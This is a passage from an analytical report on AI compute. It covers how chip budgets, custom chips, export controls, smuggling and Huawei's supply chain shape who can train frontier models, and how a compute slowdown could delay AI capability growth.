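The startup gets the capability after four years. Over that time, the effective computing power that each company can train with grows 100-fold, and the ratio between them stays constant. The large developer has therefore probably found other capabilities by then that the startup can't afford.

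The difference in quality can still shrink. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, 100 times the computation cuts the reducible part of a model's loss to 44% of its earlier value. If the large developer's loss starts 0.10 above the minimum, the startup's starts 0.23 above it. Four years later they are 0.044 and 0.10 above it, so the gap has fallen from 0.13 to 0.06. Pilz and colleagues argue that the difference can also shrink on tasks with a ceiling on performance. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget helps little there. But in trading or law, where models compete directly, even a small lead may decide who wins.

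The example also assumes fixed budgets, but actual budgets have been far from fixed. OpenAI's spending on computing is set to triple in 2026. If the large developer tripled its budget every year and the startup didn't, the ratio between them would grow from 100 to 8,100 in four years.

The cost advantage of a custom chip matters far less than the size of a company's budget. If a competitor pays 1.5 times as much as Google for the same computing power, then at the rate of progress in the example, it can match Google's current cost about four months later.

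Pilz and colleagues apply this to dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes or designing biological weapons. The largest developers will probably discover these first and others will reach them later, so governments have some time to prepare if the developers test their models and share what they find. They have less time if a developer publishes its model's weights, because then nobody else has to pay for the training. The startup in the example had to wait four years, but in cyber capabilities the best model with published weights, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI.

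### Universities

A university group could rent eight H100s for a month for around $10,000 to $12,000. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, the chips would perform about 8 × 10²¹ operations in that time. Training Grok 4 took about 60,000 times as many. Even training GPT-3, which dates from 2020, would take these eight chips three years.

No one has a good count of how many AI chips universities own. Epoch AI's ownership data don't list universities separately. About 17% of the world's computing power belongs to owners other than the hyperscalers, Chinese companies, CoreWeave and xAI. That 17% includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed national projects and companies such as Tesla, so the universities' share must be much smaller. Universities can also rent chips from the hyperscalers, but then they compete with companies that can pay far more.

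Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm, counts mentions of chips in published papers, which gives some indication of the hardware that open research uses. Nvidia still dominates. Mentions of Apple's chips rose from 741 to 998, well ahead of AMD's 472, probably because many researchers run models on their own Macs. Mentions of TPUs fell by 7% while Google's production of them grew several times over. The count includes papers by company researchers, and many papers don't name their hardware. Still, the growth in custom chips seems to have largely bypassed open research.

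This limits what outsiders can check. The open studies of repeated text and small datasets mostly used models with at most two billion parameters, and nobody without a frontier developer's budget can find out whether the results hold for models a thousand times as large. Research on finished models is much easier. Kimi K2.6 fits on a single server with eight H200s, so a university that can pay for one can study a model close to the frontier. With closed models, it can study only what the developers let outsiders see.

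### The United States, China and everyone else

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and about 18% in all other countries combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI bases these figures on customs records and adds the chips China makes itself.

Companies can control computing power located outside their home countries. American companies run data centres in many countries, and Chinese companies can legally rent American chips in data centres outside China. The figure for China excludes these rented chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) also treats counts of Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds, because China discloses so little about them.

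A separate calculation for China gives a similar result. By the end of 2025, Chinese companies had legally bought or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000. Together that is about 1.9 million, or 9% of the world total.

### Export controls and smuggling

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia responded with the H20, a slower chip that met the limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which provided only about 220,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, at more than $80,000 per H100-equivalent. An H200 sells for about $25,000. This comparison somewhat overstates China's disadvantage, because Nvidia had cut the H20's arithmetic speed much more than its memory, and the chip was still useful for inference. In April 2025 the US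 government began requiring a licence for the H20. It relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

Each tightening also made smuggling more profitable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives two estimates of the amount smuggled. The first starts from court cases and press reports about chips that went missing on their way to legitimate customers, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. Adjusting the total for allegations that may be false, chips that never reached China, and undetected smuggling gives a median of about 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of black-market dealers in China by their likely sales and comes to about 700,000.

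The combined estimate of 660,000 has a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that gets detected, which Epoch AI puts anywhere from 10% to 80%. Trade statistics offer some support for the estimate, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. If the central estimate is right, about a third of China's computing power arrived illegally. The controls have clearly failed to stop all smuggling, but even the top of the range is less than a third of the computing power Google owns.

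In 2026 the US government opened the way for sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues against this. It calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. They would also provide more than one and a half times all the computing power China had at the end of 2025. Nvidia had licences for some sales by January but hadn't yet shipped any.

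As long as memory is short, such sales would probably take it from other buyers. Three million H200s contain as much HBM as about 1.5 million of Nvidia's newer B300s. Companies that apply for a licence must certify that their exports won't reduce the supply to American customers, according to IFP, a think tank in Washington, but the rule gives no method for checking this.

### Huawei's separate supply chain

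Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and in 2025 it overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in the country. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, they would provide as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's total. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia released in 2022.

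Huawei can't use TSMC's factories. Its main supplier is the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which can't buy ASML's most advanced machines and fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does with its 3-nanometre process. Many of SMIC's large dies are also defective. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that SMIC therefore gave only a small part of its capacity to AI chips, because smaller phone processors were more profitable.

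Memory is the tighter limit for now. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will have HBM made in China. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, which restricts them mainly to processing prompts. Most of the rest will rely on HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the controls tightened or obtained through smugglers. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

Chinese companies are building more capacity to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but Nvidia's chips are also improving. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable HBM as China can supply to Huawei, and will get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei would then produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. Smuggling in ten times China's own supply of HBM would raise that to only 11%.

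Some accounts overstate how far Huawei is behind Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations writes that a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch AI's figures, a 13-fold increase would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's 2026 output. If Nvidia's output then grows 2.5 times in 2027, Huawei would need about a 33-fold increase, which it is also very unlikely to achieve.

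Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows the effect of the weaker chips. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and company statements to estimate that the site had 81,000 H100-equivalents by August 2026, and that another building will bring it to 104,000 in late December. That would be about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

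China can evidently put up buildings and supply them with power. But Horinger's computers need 170 megawatts, and the mix of Nvidia chips and TPUs that American developers used in 2025 would deliver about twice as much computing power from the same electricity. The site cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, including the buildings, while racks of Nvidia's GB200 cost less than $20,000, excluding the building and its cooling.

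The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at another site in Inner Mongolia (Channel Insider, *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center*, 2026). They would provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents, as much as Horinger has now. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, so one customer's data centre would take about half of the year's production.

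## What chip supply implies for the pace of AI progress

A developer's computing power grows when the world spends more on AI chips, when each dollar buys more performance, or when the developer gets a larger share of the total. The three effects multiply:

growth in a developer's compute = growth in world spending × growth in performance per dollar × growth in the developer's share

In 2025, the hyperscalers raised their capital spending by about 70%, and chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. New computing capacity grew 2.7-fold, more than the 2.2-fold growth these two figures would predict, perhaps because AI chips took up a growing part of the spending. The world's total installed capacity tripled, while OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled, so the company's share of the total rose by about a third.

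Custom chips give their owners more performance per dollar, and when memory is scarce they also move supply from one buyer to another. They add much less to the world's total computing power than to their owners' supply.

### What made training runs larger

Epoch AI estimated how fast the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of a training run have grown for frontier models, using the ten largest by computation. The ranges in the table run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

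| Factor | Growth per year | Range | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |
| Length of the run | 1.53-fold | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |

The shares are based on the logarithms of the growth rates because the factors multiply. The breakdown covers frontier models developed after 2018, so it leaves out the years when developers first switched to GPUs. If the data start in 2017, speed per chip grows 1.6-fold a year. If the breakdown includes only the five largest models, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth.

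Faster chips therefore explain only about a quarter of the growth. Better chip design also contributes indirectly, because developers can buy more chips when each one costs less. The table includes this effect under the number of chips.

Training time will probably stop growing first. Epoch AI expects runs to reach their longest sensible length, about nine months, around 2027, with a 90% range of August 2025 to September 2029. Without longer runs, the other two factors in the table give growth of only 2.4-fold a year. Developers can make up the difference by connecting more chips, but they would then need a larger share of the world's supply.

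### What forecasters expected in 2018 and 2022

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months (more than tenfold growth a year). OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years, partly because many startups were developing AI-specific chips and expected large gains in operations per watt within a year or two. It also saw room for spending to grow, because the hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI also wrote that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and physics would limit their efficiency.

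Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, soon questioned such "astoundingly fast" growth. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, calculated its cost. If the price of computation stayed constant, the largest training run on the trend line would cost $450 million at the end of 2021, $13.25 billion (as much as the search for the Higgs boson) by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026. If a dollar instead bought twice as much computation every two years, the cost would still pass US GDP in May 2027. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and perhaps already had.

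Lohn and Musser were right about the trend. Epoch AI has since found that growth in training compute slowed around 2018, to about fourfold a year at the frontier. Lohn and Musser's trend line reached just over a million petaFLOPS-days, or about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, at the end of 2021. It would have reached the size of Grok 4's training run in the second half of 2022. By the time xAI released Grok 4 in 2025, the line had reached about a thousand times that size.

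CSET's *AI and Compute* was less accurate about what would follow. It predicted that progress would depend far more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in computation, but Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much computation as GPT-3. The report also called communication between processors arguably the main obstacle to larger models, when one of the largest had used 4,480 GPUs. A few years later, xAI built a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s to train Grok 3.

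CSET's estimate of chip supply was also far too high. It assumed that about 35 million accelerators a year went into data centres, while Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped only about 20 million AI chips in total by the end of 2025. CSET had warned that its number was probably too high. The error didn't weaken its conclusion, because a smaller supply would have ended the trend even sooner.

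OpenAI was right that specialised chips and larger budgets would keep training runs growing, but growth slowed from more than tenfold a year to four- or fivefold. This record gives good reason to expect growth to slow again when costs or supplies reach a limit, but not to expect it to stop.

### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI argued that another slowdown is likely within a few years. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole, which is possible only while their share of the total grows. Once that share can't rise any further, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's supply. In Josh You's example, the two companies start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly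 80% within five.

Newer figures shorten this estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 18% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025, and world capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If the two companies' computing power grows fourfold a year and world capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold, their share rises by a factor of 4/2.6, or 1.54, each year. It reaches 100% after ln(1/0.18) / ln(1.54), or about four years, at the end of 2029. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

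| Share at the end of 2025 | Yearly growth of the two companies | Yearly growth of the world | Years to reach half | Years to reach all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 4-fold | 2.6-fold | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 24% | 4-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 18% | 4-fold | 3-fold | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| 18% | 5-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 18% | 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 7.1 | 12.0 |

The 24% figure is based on chips starting to run six months after their sale instead of three, so fewer were running at the end of 2025. The longer delay changes the result by less than a year. The growth rate of the two companies affects the result much more, and it is hard to estimate. OpenAI expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025, its power use would grow 2.5-fold a year. With chips that are 40% more efficient each year, its computing power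 would grow 3.5-fold a year.

Spending shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Computing power would grow faster than spending if prices were falling as usual, but *You* mentions that the hourly price of GPUs rose about 30% in 2026. At that higher price, four times the spending buys only about three times the computing power.

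Half of the world's AI chips is a more realistic limit for two companies than all of them, because Google, Meta, Chinese companies and many smaller users will keep some. In the first row of the table, the two companies reach half in the spring of 2028. That limit would be reached sooner if Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI also increased their use fourfold a year, since the five developers together already used about 38% of the chips at the end of 2025.

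The developers could avoid a slowdown if the whole industry grew faster. You estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If computing power per dollar improves 30% a year, growing total computing power fourfold a year requires spending to grow about 3.1 times a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $3.1 trillion in 2028 and $9.5 trillion in 2029. You concludes that this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. Even without that acceleration, he does not expect progress to stop, because constant spending would still add chips for years and the chips would keep improving.

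*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* suggests that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit but could become one later. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic's five largest compute deals will average roughly $103 billion a year once all the capacity has arrived, while its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was running at about $46 billion a year. *Slowdown After 2028* expects funding to reach its limit around 2029 unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, it expects the world to take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in pre-training compute.

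### Moving compute from other uses

Developers can get some of the extra computing power by outbidding other users. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* argues that better models bring in more revenue from the same chips, so their developers can pay more to rent them. In its example, if an AI as good as a human software engineer could run on one H100, the chip might rent for more than $250,000 a year, 15 times the current spot price. A small laboratory or a company running a recommendation system couldn't pay that much. The post acknowledges that millions of additional AI engineers would lower the value of each one. Its argument suggests that high prices will move computing power to the leading developers faster, so they will sooner exhaust the supply they can take from other users.

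A developer can also shift its own computing power from customers to research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, of which at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Moving the rest from customers to research would increase that amount by at most about half. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and customers in 2025, so it could roughly double its research computing. But both companies need revenue to pay for their chips, and their customers want more computing power too. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while supply grows three- to fourfold.

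Final training runs can grow faster than a developer's total compute for a while, because they use only a small part of its research compute. If they use a tenth of it and the total stays fixed, they can grow at most tenfold before nothing is left for experiments. At fivefold a year, they would reach that limit in less than a year and a half. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that developers could keep training runs growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, even if their total compute grew more slowly. But this would leave a smaller share of compute for experiments, which most developers use to find better algorithms and to test a design before they spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training it.

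### Better algorithms and falling prices

Better training methods can partly replace chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year, so the same performance takes that much less computation. Multiplying this factor by the growth in actual computation gives the growth in effective compute.

With training compute growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and takes 1.7 years to increase a hundredfold. If training compute grows only 2.6-fold a year, effective compute grows 7.8-fold, and a hundredfold increase takes 2.2 years. This large slowdown in compute growth would lengthen each hundredfold step by about half a year, provided that algorithms kept improving as fast as before.

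Prices are falling even faster. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest model that reached each score over time on five tests in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

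Chips have improved by about 30% per dollar each year, so they account for a factor of 1.3. The remaining factor of 10 comes from better models, better software, and changes in profit margins. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. Part of the early drop in price would then come from lower profits rather than from using less computation.

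The rate of decline also depends heavily on the test. Roodman and Bye found annual declines of 16- to 19-fold for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. *The Price of Progress* cites separate estimates of 24.5-fold for one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold for another.

These figures measure how quickly an existing capability becomes cheaper, which helps its users and smaller developers. They don't measure how quickly developers will reach a capability that no model has yet. A developer might match last year's model at one-thirteenth of the price by training a smaller model on its outputs, but it is harder to produce a model better than any existing one this way. Falling prices also free chips for research only if customers don't use the savings to buy more, and so far they have bought more.

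### Whether better algorithms need more compute

The half-year estimate was based on the assumption that algorithms improve at the same rate however much compute researchers have. Researchers disagree about this. Progress in algorithms may depend on compute, because testing a new training method takes experiments that use compute, and some methods bring large gains only in large models.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI companies can replace the compute they use for experiments with people's thinking, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is high, a laboratory whose researchers (human or AI) become ten times as productive makes much faster progress on the same chips. If it is zero, the laboratory needs researchers and chips in fixed proportions and can't test the extra ideas without more chips.

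A shortage of chips will slow AI researchers much less if they can learn what they need from small experiments. In the paper's baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes. But the elasticity of substitution between them falls to about zero in a version that accounts for experiments at the scale of frontier models, which need more compute every year. Both estimates rest on limited data about research compute and wages.

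*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, lists algorithmic innovations in openly published frontier models and estimates how many operations it took to develop each one. Some took a lot of computation because the researchers had to train large models. If governments restricted chips, they would therefore also slow the development of algorithms that might make the restriction ineffective.

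Even a method that takes no experiments to discover may need a lot of computing power to be useful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes could account for most of the progress in algorithms between 2017 and 2023. These were the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the switch from the 2020 scaling rule to the Chinchilla rule, under which parameters and tokens grow together. Both changes bring larger gains at larger scale.

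To illustrate the second change, suppose a developer scales GPT-3 up or down by the 2020 rule, with 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the text for every tenfold increase in computation. The table shows how many times less computation a balanced model would need to reach the same loss, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula.

| Computation under the 2020 rule | Saving from the Chinchilla rule |
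|---|---|
| A thousandth of GPT-3's | 1.05-fold |
| Equal to GPT-3's | 1.6-fold |
| 100 times GPT-3's | 5-fold |

The discovery barely helped university groups with small budgets, but it helped frontier developers more with each larger training run, even though nobody had improved it further. A study that measures progress by date would show steady gains in algorithms over this period, although those gains came partly from growth in compute.

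*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which capability is proportional to training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality beyond the level of compute adds nothing. With 10 units of compute, capability can never exceed 10 × 10, or 100, however good the algorithms become. Doubling the compute raises that ceiling to 400. In this case, an AI that improved its own algorithms on a fixed set of chips would eventually stop getting better, though it might still find better ways to train small models.

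*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI systems that take over tasks from human researchers while running on a fixed stock of chips. It treats compute only as a source of AI labour and leaves the need for experiments to future research, so it can't show how serious that need is.

The evidence that large gains depend on scale seems strong for the years up to 2023, but it comes mostly from two changes to pre-training. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have become important since then, and gains from them may depend on scale differently. A forecast that holds the rate of algorithmic progress constant while compute growth slows is probably too optimistic, though nobody knows by how much.

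### How much a slowdown would delay new capabilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a compute slowdown would delay AI progress, assuming that algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from the AI evaluation organisation METR. A model has a 50% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

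Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(algorithmic efficiency × training compute)

rate of improvement in efficiency ∝ efficiency^(1−β) × (experimental compute)^λ

F is a function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The constant λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. After a while, efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If the growth rate of all research compute halves, both training compute and efficiency grow half as fast, and so does the time horizon. (Growth rates here are logarithmic, so half of fourfold growth is twofold growth.)

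This result requires F to be a power law, in which each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose training methods hardly varied with size. A single power law explained about 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after adjusting for how well each model balanced parameters and training text. They don't consider this decisive, because they had only two families and the gains seemed to level off slightly in the largest models.

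Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, as reported in September 2025. The planned spending follows the past trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly. In the forecast, AI that succeeds at one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown delays harder goals more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months for two years and every 14 months after that. A goal six doublings away then arrives 18 months late, and one ten doublings away arrives 46 months late.

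If the returns to compute keep diminishing, as results from the largest models tested tentatively suggest, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven. Including human researchers as a separate input has a much smaller effect, with halved compute growth slowing growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model excludes the possibility that AI researchers could speed up algorithmic progress without more chips. If compute and labour are good substitutes, the delays would probably be shorter.

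The same rule gives a rough estimate for a developer that can no longer increase its share. OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon of its models have grown at nearly the same rate since 2018. If that continues, the time horizon would double every six months when compute grows fourfold a year, and every 8.7 months when it grows 2.6-fold. Over three years, the time horizon would grow 18-fold instead of 64-fold. This is a substantial delay, but a time horizon of one day would still grow to several weeks.

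Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reaches a similar conclusion from the behaviour of investors. Few investors will pay for a thousandfold increase in computing power at once. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase and see how much revenue the resulting models bring in before deciding on the next step. Each step also takes longer than the last, because a small project can rent chips immediately, a larger one needs a new data centre, and the largest needs new chip factories. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait. If the trend at the time had continued, one developer would have had $1 trillion worth of computing hardware around 2030, but longer waits would delay this to about 2035.

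The estimate is rough, and the same article mentions eight months per tenfold increase. OpenAI's spending has also not yet followed the forecast. The article assumed growth of 2.2-fold a year from 2025, but OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026. Investors have evidently not waited for full proof of returns, perhaps because revenue has grown so fast. Companies have also signed long-term contracts for memory and chips through 2028, so they have made some decisions sooner than the article forecast.

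### AI that helps design chips

AI could offset part of a slowdown by helping to design better chips, which could in turn train better AI and speed up the next round of improvements. The gains reported so far, such as the nine-month design of OpenAI's Jalapeño and Amazon's more efficient training circuit, are useful but modest. These reports come from companies that sell AI or chips, and none compares the results with those of a similar team working without AI.

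Faster design lets each new generation of chips arrive sooner. If AI cuts nine months from a company's chip design time and chips improve by 30% a year, the company gets a lead of about 22%. The lead lasts as long as competitors design at the old speed. It doesn't grow unless AI keeps shortening the process or finds better designs than people would have.

AI can also write kernels, the low-level programs that run operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip. A better kernel needs no new hardware, so a developer can use it on all its chips within days. But the chip's peak speed limits the gain. A training run at 40% of peak could become at most 2.5 times as fast, and some of the lost time comes from communication and failures that no kernel can remove. Epoch AI found, from only 22 models, that utilisation, the share of peak speed that developers achieve, has grown about 1.1-fold a year.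 Even the full 2.5-fold gain would match only about one year of growth in the world's computing capacity.

Text generation may have slightly more room for speedup. Epoch AI's test results best fit chips using only 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, and full use would make generation 3.3 times as fast. AI might also avoid these limits by finding methods that need fewer operations or read less data, but these would be algorithmic improvements and may need large experiments.

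New chip designs still have to be made in the same factories. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to an existing chip factory takes about two years, because the machines alone take 12 to 18 months to arrive. A new leading-edge factory takes four to five years, including permits, and a large power plant takes two to three. AI might help plan these projects, and robots might eventually help build them, but Epoch AI calls such effects very speculative. Data centres typically take one to two years, though a company in a hurry can build one faster. xAI built its first Colossus site in 122 days.

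While memory is scarce, AI can add most to the world's computing power by designing chips that do more work per gigabyte of memory. If every new chip did 30% more work per gigabyte, the computing capacity added that year would rise by 30% without any new factories. Designers would need to finish the designs well before production starts, so AI's work in December 2026 will have little effect on the chips companies install in 2027.
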